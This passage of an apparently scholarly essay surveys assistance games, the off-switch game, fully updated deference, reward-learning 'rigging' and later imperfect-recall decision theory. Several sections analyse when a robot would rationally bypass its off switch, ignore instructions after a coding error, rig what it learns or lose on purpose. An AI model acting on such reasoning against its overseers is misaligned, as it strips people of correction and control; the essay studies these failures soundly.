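Because the robot shares the human's reward, if it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, it will try to get coffee for her, not for itself. The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot what she likes. By contrast, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, assumes that a person does each task in the way that is best for that task alone.

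In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From that choice, the robot would infer only that θ is above 1/2, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

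Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot tracks only the state of the world and its credences about θ. This makes the best pair of policies much easier to compute, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. The best pair of policies is ex ante optimal for the two players as a team, but it assumes that they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, which a real person and her robot would not do.

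### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, a robot is considering an act worth U to a human. It can act without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the act and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

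Suppose the robot has credence 0.6 that the act is worth +10 and credence 0.4 that it is worth −10, and the human knows which. The three options are worth

Act: 0.6·10 − 0.4·10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6.

The robot should defer to the human if the human is rational. Deferring is then never worse than the alternatives, for the same reason that a diner who will learn her tastes before she orders is never worse off with a larger menu. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some credence to the act being good and some to its being bad.

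This depends on her decision being evidence about U. If the switch instead went off at random and left the robot running with probability r, waiting would be worth only 2r. A robot that can't learn anything more about its objective can replace its candidate utility functions with their mean, as Boutilier's program did. In this case, the robot should then act rather than wait.

### A human who makes mistakes

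Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e. She may stop a good act, or allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6·(1 − e)·10 − 0.4·e·10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. Above that rate, the robot does better to act without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If its credence that the act is good is p, with p at least 1/2, and the person's error rate is e, then deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should therefore defer only if e is below 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

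The threshold is lower still if a wrong act would do little harm. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant should book without asking.

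Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer him an off switch. Their own model of human error makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. A person lets the act go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, she errs 27 per cent of the time when the act is worth ±10 and 48 per cent of the time when it is worth ±1. A robot with credence 0.6 that the act is good will defer to her on the first decision but not on the second. This pattern is reassuring only if large harms are easy for people to recognise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the assumptions behind such formulas unrealistic, and shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, the robot's choice depends on just five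 statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if a designer tries to secure its deference by making it less sure of what the human wants than its evidence warrants, especially when it has many possible acts to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

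### A human who lacks information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the machine knows something the human doesn't, the best joint plan sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, even if the human never makes a mistake.

Suppose an assistant can buy Alice the last ticket to London. Only the assistant can see whether it is for an early or a late train, and only Alice knows whether she has a morning meeting. All four combinations are equally likely, and staying at home is worth 0.

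| | Meeting | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Early train | 6 | −2 |
| Late train | −8 | 4 |

The assistant can ask "Shall I buy it?" but can't describe the train. If it always asks, Alice will refuse when she has a meeting and accept when she doesn't, which is worth 0.5 on average. A better plan, worth 2, is to buy early tickets without asking and ask only about late ones. Alice can then infer from the question that the train is late, and she accepts only if she has no meeting.

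If the assistant could tell her which train it was, always asking would be worth 2.5. More communication never makes the best plan worse, but the paper finds that a limited channel can lead the machine to defer less often, because a few words may make a new plan possible without giving the human all the relevant information.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

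This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that defers because people know more about its objective would do even better to learn the objective by observing them. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer.

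Suppose our robot watches the human for a month and becomes 99 per cent sure that the act is good. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring is now worth 10(0.99 − 0.05) = 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so it acts.

Supporters of assistance games can reply that the human should want this, because a robot whose credence is well founded is more likely to be right than she is. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where a machine's confidence is misplaced. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI system that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It could learn a great deal from people about colours without ever doubting that it should make paperclips.

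### Candidates that leave out the truth

The paperclip machine's candidate objectives all share the same mistake. In the off-switch game, suppose the act is really worth −10, but the robot's only candidates rate it at +10 and +5. Under either candidate, switching the robot off would be an error. If the robot thinks there is any chance that the human will make this error, it will prefer acting to deferring, however unsure it is between the two candidates.

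*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore human instructions. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better whatever θ is, so the robot ignores any instruction to take the safe one. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the human's expected value by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value for her.

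Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because a faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts on the risky one. Her payoff is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

This protection disappears if the robot can reach its goal in a way that leaves nobody able to give it the shutdown command. Carey considers adding to the robot's utility whatever it would lose by shutting down, but a trivial reward for avoiding the switch defeats this. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified part of the program is correct. A robot with every possible objective on its list would avoid the problem, but he argues that nobody could compute with such a list.

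### Assumptions about updating

Neth's objection applies even if the list is complete. The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information, which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its credences by Bayes' rule.

Neth doubts that an advanced machine would be certain of this. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a machine that understands itself as a physical system will know that its updating could go wrong. Suppose the human in our example never errs and the robot may choose freely after hearing her, but the robot draws the wrong conclusion with probability d. By the same calculation as before, listening is then worth 6 − 10d, so the robot does better not listening if d is above 0.4. Neth cites his earlier result that any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, makes it rational to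 refuse free information in some situation.

A machine might also follow a different decision theory, such as Lara Buchak's, which lets agents give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Agents who do so sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Many people weigh risks this way and might want their machines to do the same.

Neth also separates learning from deferring. If the human errs 45 per cent of the time, a robot that has to obey her expects 1.5 from asking, so it acts instead. A robot that can hear her answer and then choose has nothing to lose by asking. But after she says no, its credence that the act is good is still

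(0.6·0.45) ÷ (0.6·0.45 + 0.4·0.55) ≈ 0.55,

so it goes ahead anyway.

A defender could say that a robot with sensible credences is right to ignore such an unreliable person. Neth replies that deference was meant to protect people when designers can't specify the right objective, and that specifying the right initial credences is presumably just as hard. I think this is the strongest part of his case because it doesn't depend on exotic decision theories.

 

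### Machines without a preference about shutdown

Some researchers would prefer a machine that doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows how demanding this is. The theorem covers agents whose preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and concern only the outcomes of pressing the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will reliably cause it to be pressed if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

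The theorem does not rule out an agent with a gap in its preferences, which prefers neither option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with Russell's by treating the shutdown problem as a special kind of assistance game. In this game, the human's message contains both a shutdown command and information about her preferences. The machine has preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown, and neither may depend on the other.

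### Learning that the learner can steer

A machine that learns its objective while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong observed that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues defined two conditions that a learning process should meet.

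A learning process gives a probability P(R|h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R|μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ)P(μ|h).

The environment then determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's actions can only help it learn which environment it is in.

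The weaker condition concerns averages. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σₕ P(h|π) Σ_R P(R|h)R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains independent of the agent's policy from any later point on. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

In one example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. He gets a reward of 10 if he learns that he should be a banker and 1 if he learns that he should be a doctor.

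| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the second case, the child can't favour either career on average. But if the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on which parent he asks, not on any fact about the world. This matters, for example, for a chess program that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and rewarded when that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward so that it earns points when its opponent wins. The two reward functions remain equally likely, but the program will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is easier than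 winning.

In the third case, the child asks his mother because 10 is more than 1. If asking her loses him a point whichever career is right, he still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking his father would be better by both reward functions, giving 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Normalising the two functions could remove this incentive, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to a sure loss of this kind under some relabelling of its reward functions.

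They also trained a simulated agent on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, it still assigned probability ½ to each career, so it took the money and calculated its reward as ½·10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, its reward was −0.1.

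One remedy is to base the objective on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person would have written had the agent stayed off. On the grid, an agent that took the mother's hypothetical answer as correct went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. But designers have to define such a process carefully in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

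The assistance game avoids rigging by definition, because θ is drawn at random before anyone acts. In practice, θ has to correspond to something real. It is hard to say what that would be for the woman with the job offers if moving abroad would change what she cares about, because her preferences at forty would then depend partly on the advice she took at twenty-five.

### Building houses in Minecraft

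Most early experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten or fewer possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each incorrect change.

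A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for a good action.

To train the assistant, the researchers built a simulated human. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and combined a model that imitated them with one that planned ahead. They compared the assistant with two others, one that predicted what the person would do next and one that also imitated an expert helper. Each assistant worked with the simulated human on 1,000 houses.

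| Assistant | Actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitating assistant an average of 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. The assistance-game assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break. When it built a wall too high and the participant removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

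These results show that a machine can act usefully while unsure which of a vast number of objectives is correct, and can treat a correction as evidence. They don't test the argument about the off switch, because the assistant can only move, wait, and place or break blocks, and has no switch to disable. It also can't change the plan, so it can't rig what it learns. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment only weakly tests Carey's objection.

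The assistant's success also depends on its model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates why with a simpler building task that has two possible target shapes. The robot should interpret where the person puts a block in light of her whole policy. It can infer her goal from the block's position if she would put it there for only one of the shapes, but it learns nothing about her goal if she would put it there for either.

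Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would know the task. But the designers would still have to supply the list of tasks, and Carey's objection would apply to anything users want that the list leaves out.

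## Computing good policies for forgetful agents, 2018 to 2026

Under Wei Dai's updateless rule, the absentminded driver repeats at the exit the calculation he did in the bar. This is easy when he has only one probability to choose. But an organisation like Isbell's may have hundreds of agents who each need instructions for many situations. Even if the organisation accepted that the ex ante optimal policy is the right one, it might be unable to follow it, because nobody knows a fast general method for finding it.

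An agent with perfect recall can work out her policy by starting from the last decisions and working backwards, and the time this takes grows only modestly with the size of the problem. A forgetful agent can't always do this, because the best action at an information set may depend on which of its decision points she has probably reached, and that depends on her other choices.

### A policy's value as a polynomial

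Tewolde and colleagues give an example that we can read as a longer version of the driver's road. There are now three identical exits, and his home is at the third. Getting home is worth 10, passing all three exits is worth 1, and turning off too early is worth 0. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is

U = c³ + 10c²(1 − c) = 10c² − 9c³.

The slope, 20c − 27c², is zero at c = 20/27, or about 0.74. This is his best policy, worth about 1.83, compared with 1 for always continuing.

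In every problem of this kind, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as in the earlier proof about CDT. An outcome that takes three decisions contributes a product of three probabilities, so the degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions on any path. The product looks like xyz if the three decisions belong to different information sets, and like x³ or x²(1 − x) if they all belong to one.

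Without absentmindedness, each product contains at most one probability from any information set. If we hold the rest of the policy fixed, the expected payoff is a linear function of the probabilities at that set, and a linear function has a maximum at an endpoint. The agent can therefore replace her random choices with definite actions, one information set at a time, without lowering her expected payoff, as Isbell found. Repeated visits to one information set raise the degree of the payoff function, which may then peak between the endpoints, as the driver's does at 20/27.

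We can also turn polynomials into decision problems. Suppose we want to maximise 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable is between 0 and 1. Let a fair coin send a driver down one of two roads. One road has two junctions marked X and one marked Y, and pays 4 if he turns left at all three. The other has junctions marked X, Y and Z, and costs him 6 if he turns left at all three. Every other route pays nothing. He can read the marks but doesn't know which road he is on or what he has already passed. If he turns left with probabilities x, y and z at the three kinds of junction, his expected payoff is

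½·4x²y − ½·6xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz.

Choosing a policy under imperfect recall is therefore equivalent to maximising a polynomial over probability vectors, which are lists of probabilities that add up to 1.

### How hard the best policy is to find

Suppose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether an agent can reach a target value. We need only tell apart problems where some policy reaches the target and problems where every policy falls short by at least a fixed margin. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues build on a 1992 proof by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo to show that this task is NP-complete for any constant margin below 1/8. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

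A card game shows where the 1/8 comes from. A company must fix a yes-or-no answer to each of several hundred questions. An inspector draws a card at random from a pack. Each card lists three of the questions with an approved answer to each, and the company passes if at least one of its answers matches. A different clerk answers each question without seeing the card or hearing the other clerks.

If the clerks toss coins, they give no approved answer one time in eight, so they pass with probability 7/8. Deciding whether some set of answers passes on every card is a standard NP-complete problem. Johan Håstad proved that it is just as hard to distinguish packs on which the company can always pass from packs on which it can do barely better than tossing coins. The best possible pass probabilities for the two kinds of pack differ by almost 1/8.

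The clerks aren't absentminded, and there are many of them. But the 2024 paper shows that finding the best policy can be hard even with a single information set that the agent enters at most twice, if she has many actions and the margin can shrink as the problem grows. These results concern the hardest cases and don't make the driver's problem difficult, since he has only two actions.

### Checking one decision at a time

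An agent who can't find the best policy could look for one that she has no reason to change at any single decision. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) develops this idea for games with any number of players. It treats a forgetful player as several selves, each of whom controls only her present action and expects the others to follow the policy. A multiselves equilibrium is a set of policies that none of these selves wants to depart from.

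They prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium. In a single-agent game, the agent's best policy is always one. When there are opponents, however, a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing her whole policy, may not exist.

In their example, an absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the exits. A camera at the second exit always catches her. If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first with probability q, she escapes with probability

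p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any fixed q, this curve bends upwards, so the driver's best policy is either to always continue or to always turn off. But the policeman can catch a predictable driver, and she would then want to switch, so there is no Nash equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each exit.

In one multiselves equilibrium, p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45, and she escapes about 38 per cent of the time. If she could commit to always turning off while the policeman kept to this q, she would escape 55 per cent of the time. No other value of p would give her a lower chance of escape against this q than 0.62 does. A multiselves equilibrium always exists, but it may be a poor policy. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach is less relevant when a player has more control over her future actions.

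### Equilibria for CDT and EDT

Game theorists call a policy a CDT equilibrium if it passes the causal test from the Sleeping Beauty problem, and an EDT equilibrium if it passes the evidential test. The best policy passes both tests. In the causal test, the agent considers changing only her present action, while in the evidential test she considers making the same change at every visit to the information set.

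*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the CDT equilibria are exactly the first-order optima of U, the policies from which U does not slope upward in any allowed direction. The proof uses the fact that causal payoffs are proportional to the slopes of U.

A first-order optimum can be the worst policy available. On the road with three exits, the slope 20c − 27c² is also zero at c = 0, where the driver always turns off and gets nothing. If he continued just once, he would turn off at the second exit and still get nothing, so he has no reason to change. Multiplying every payoff by a million would make his loss a million times larger but still give him no reason to change.

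EDT rules out this policy because, with only one information set, the EDT equilibria are exactly the best policies. With several information sets, EDT can fail in the same way. In the game with red and blue rooms, Beauty would have no reason to start pressing the button even if pressing in both rooms paid £1 million instead of £2.

The 2024 paper compares how hard it is to find each kind of policy to high precision.

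| Goal | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |

We can solve problems in the classes PLS and CLS by improving a candidate solution until no improvement remains, although this may take an enormous number of steps. The search moves between separate options in PLS and through a continuous space in CLS. Computer scientists believe that CLS problems are easier than PLS problems in general, and that neither class is as hard as NP-complete problems. PPAD contains problems that are guaranteed a solution by a fixed-point theorem, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. A typical problem in Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder than NP, is to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply.

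The single-agent result for EDT assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. With several agents, a Nash or EDT equilibrium may not exist, so the entries for these equilibria concern whether one does.

CDT equilibria are easier to compute partly because they are easier to check. The agent only has to compare the slopes for her available actions. To check an EDT equilibrium, she has to maximize a polynomial in all her probabilities at an information set, which can be difficult if she has many actions. Fast methods exist for finding a rougher approximation to a CDT equilibrium, and to an EDT equilibrium when the number of actions is limited. But she can't use them to find the best equilibrium, because it is NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium of either kind reaches a given target.

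### Regret matching

The usual way to find a first-order optimum is gradient descent, which here repeatedly moves the policy a short distance in the direction that raises U fastest. Regret matching, a method very successful in poker programs, doesn't require choosing a step length, as gradient descent does. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then gives each action a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. A variant called regret matching plus resets negative totals to zero after every step.

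Suppose the driver starts by continuing with probability c = ½ and exiting with probability e = ½. The slope of c³ + 10c²e is 3c² + 20ce = 5.75 for continuing and 10c² = 2.5 for exiting. The average under his policy is 4.125. Continuing beats that by 1.625, so its total is 1.625, while exiting's total is zero, and the next policy is always to continue. Under that policy, exiting beats the average by 7, so c falls to 1.625/8.625, or 0.19. The next values of c are 0.38, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.74, and the last is almost exactly the best policy.

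Until recently there was no general guarantee that regret matching would reach a first-order optimum in problems like this one. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) partly fills this gap by proving that a version of regret matching+ converges to an approximate first-order optimum, while ordinary regret matching can take exponentially long.

### The 2026 benchmark

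In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published what they describe as the first set of benchmark problems for choice under imperfect recall. It contains 61 problems in three families, with decision trees ranging from fewer than a hundred points to about 23 million.

One family of problems models the testing of AI agents that can't tell a test from real use or remember whether they have already been tested. In the second, an AI system searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it has picked but must forget the unsuitable ones to protect their privacy, so it may waste a turn picking one of them again. The third family consists of randomly generated problems, which guard against cherry-picked examples.

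The table compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, with seven methods that look for first-order optima. It shows how often each method converged and how often its policy was at least as good as any other method's. Most problems had a four-hour time limit.

| Method | Converged | Best value among the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
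| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive regret matching plus | 80.3% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its steps, converged most often. However, the researchers ran it with 27 combinations of settings on each problem and reported the one that worked best, while regret matching has no settings to adjust. The regret-matching methods found better policies more often. On a testing problem with 540,000 points, regret matching took 19 seconds to find a policy worth 8.54, while Gurobi's best policy when its time ran out was worth 6.41.

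Gurobi's results also help in judging how much an agent loses by settling for a first-order optimum. In the main selection of results, the other methods matched the best policy on every problem that Gurobi finished, but they did less well on random problems. On one with 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, and no other method exceeded 0.65. Nobody knows the best value for the largest problems, so a method that found the highest value on one of them may still be far from the best.

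Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which these methods do badly. In one, a policy x is worth 16x²(1 − x)², so the best policy is x = ½, which is worth 1. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the policy is worth nothing, and it stays there because the slope is zero. Gradient descent finds the best policy if it starts close enough. In a second problem, x is worth 10(x²² − 0.1)² and the best policy is x = 1, worth 8.1, but both methods move towards x = 0, worth 0.1, from about 90 per cent of possible starting points.

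Good benchmark results are therefore encouraging but don't guarantee success on other problems. All the methods also need the complete decision tree, which is impossible to write out for many real problems. Reinforcement learning has been suggested for those.

### What a better memory is worth

Another approach is to change what the agent remembers. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures the benefit of perfect recall as the ratio of what an agent could get with it to what the agent can get without it. The driver on the road with three exits would get 10 if he could count them, about 5.5 times the 1.83 he gets from his best policy without recall.

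This ratio depends on the payoffs, which a designer may not know when deciding what a system should remember. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. In one example, a buyer is offered a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. An inspection can at most double her expected payoff, whatever she gains by buying a good car or refusing a bad one. They prove that for an agent with perfect recall, the largest ratio from learning everything is always a whole number.

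The value of recall need not be a whole number, as we can show by adapting another of their examples. A forgetful mountain guide meets one of five hikers, each equally likely, and then forgets which one. There are five junctions, and the route to each hiker's hut passes two of them. Each hiker shares one junction with each of two others, and hikers who share a junction need to go in opposite directions there. The guide's policy fixes a direction at each junction, so it can get at most two of the five hikers to their huts. If he remembered whom he was guiding, he could get all five there, which is 5/2 times as many.

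No set of fees for reaching the huts would make his memory more valuable than this. There are five pairs of hikers who share no junction, and each hiker belongs to two of them, so the fees for the most valuable pair must come to at least two-fifths of the total.

Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, and that the same problem for the value of recall is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Showing that memory is valuable requires finding a policy that uses it well and also showing that every forgetful policy does much worse.

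Their results exclude absentmindedness, so they apply to the guide but not the driver. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) also excludes it, by assuming that players always know how many actions have been taken, knowledge that would let the driver tell the exits apart.

A single agent never loses by remembering more, because she can ignore what she remembers. But *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* shows that in a two-player game, giving one player perfect recall can reduce both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were.

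Memory can hurt both sides in the sale of an idea. Suppose an inventor has an idea worth £100 to a company and asks £60 for it. The company won't pay before seeing the idea, but once it has seen it, it could use the idea without paying. The inventor therefore keeps the idea secret, and both get nothing. If the company could promise to forget the idea unless it paid, the inventor would show it, and the inventor would gain £60 and the company £40.

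Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose that AI agents could make such promises by running on secure hardware that deletes what they have learned and proves to outsiders which program it is running. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. The inventor would therefore still take some risk by showing the idea.

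## Both kinds of ignorance at once, 2017 to 2026

A woman who wakes up in Bostrom's incubator doesn't know which copy she is, or whether there is another. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), the most she should pay for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails depends on how much she cares about the other copy. She may not know how much she cares, since she has just come into existence and has never had to choose between her own interests and a copy's.

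### A coupon for someone unsure whom she cares about

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is a total utilitarian, who would pay up to 2/3, and that she is an average utilitarian concerned only with the copies, who would pay up to 1/2. In Armstrong's table, buying at price x has an expected value of 1 − 3x/2 for the total utilitarian and 1/2 − x for the average utilitarian. He doesn't calculate a price for someone torn between them, but it follows by simple arithmetic. The average of the two values is

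½(1 − 3x/2) + ½(1/2 − x) = 3/4 − 5x/4,

so she should buy at any price below 0.60.

Now suppose she is sure that she is selfish, but thinks it equally likely that her selfishness is physical and that it is psychological. Buying is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 in the first case and 1/2 − x in the second. The average is

½(1/2 − 3x/4) + ½(1/2 − x) = 1/2 − 7x/8,

and her highest price is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Each pair combines an attitude that would pay 2/3 with one that would pay 1/2, and her credences are equal in both. The prices differ because of the factor of two between the total utilitarian's expected values and the physically selfish agent's, which matters only when an agent's preferences are mixed. If we multiply the total utilitarian's values by k before averaging them with the average utilitarian's, the highest price becomes

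(2k + 1)/(3k + 2).

This is close to 1/2 when k is very small and close to 2/3 when k is very large, so the choice of scale can put her price anywhere in between.

Armstrong's table uses a scale on which the total and average utilitarians agree about the value of a world with one person. It would also be reasonable to make them agree about a world with two people by halving the total utilitarian's values. The price for this pair would then also be 4/7, so someone offered the coupon for 58p would buy it on Armstrong's scale and refuse it on the other.

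If she applies variance normalisation to this decision alone, it gives her no reason to prefer either option. At 55p, buying is worth 0.175 to the total utilitarian and −0.05 to the average utilitarian, and refusing is worth 0 to both. With two options, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so after rescaling, buying is worth +2 to the total utilitarian and −2 to the average utilitarian. The same tie occurs at every price between 1/2 and 2/3. A slight change in her credences would break it, since she would pay up to 2/3 with 51 per cent credence in the total view but only up to 1/2 with 49 per cent.

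She could instead compare how much the value of buying varies across a range of prices. Raising the price by 10p lowers that value by 0.15 for the total utilitarian and 0.10 for the average utilitarian, so the spreads are in a ratio of 3 to 2. Rescaling to make the spreads equal gives values of 2/3 − x and 1/2 − x, and her highest price is 7/12, or about 0.58. The physically selfish agent's value also becomes 2/3 − x, so both pairs now give the same price. However, this method discards the factor of two even where it seems meaningful, since a total utilitarian does have two people's gains to care about after tails.

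### Counting observers and counting stakes

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by its number of observers, much as expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by its stakes. Under either rule, an unlikely hypothesis can dominate if it has enough observers or high enough stakes. The usual objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, and the usual objection to expected choiceworthiness is fanaticism.

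An agent who is unsure of her values can run into the first problem by way of the second. Suppose the Presumptuous Philosopher is again offered a £1 ticket on the larger universe, which contains N copies of him instead of one and is as likely as the smaller universe. He uses no self-locating probabilities, and has credence p in total utilitarianism and 1 − p in averaging over the copies. On Armstrong's scale, his highest price is

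(pN + 1 − p)/(pN + 2 − p).

With N = 2 and p = ½, this gives 0.60, as it did for the coupon. If N is a trillion trillion and p is one in a million, he will bet on the larger universe at odds of about 10¹⁸ to 1, even though he is almost certain of the average view, under which he should bet at even odds. This happens because the other copies make the stakes enormous under the theory he thinks unlikely, although he didn't count them when forming his beliefs.

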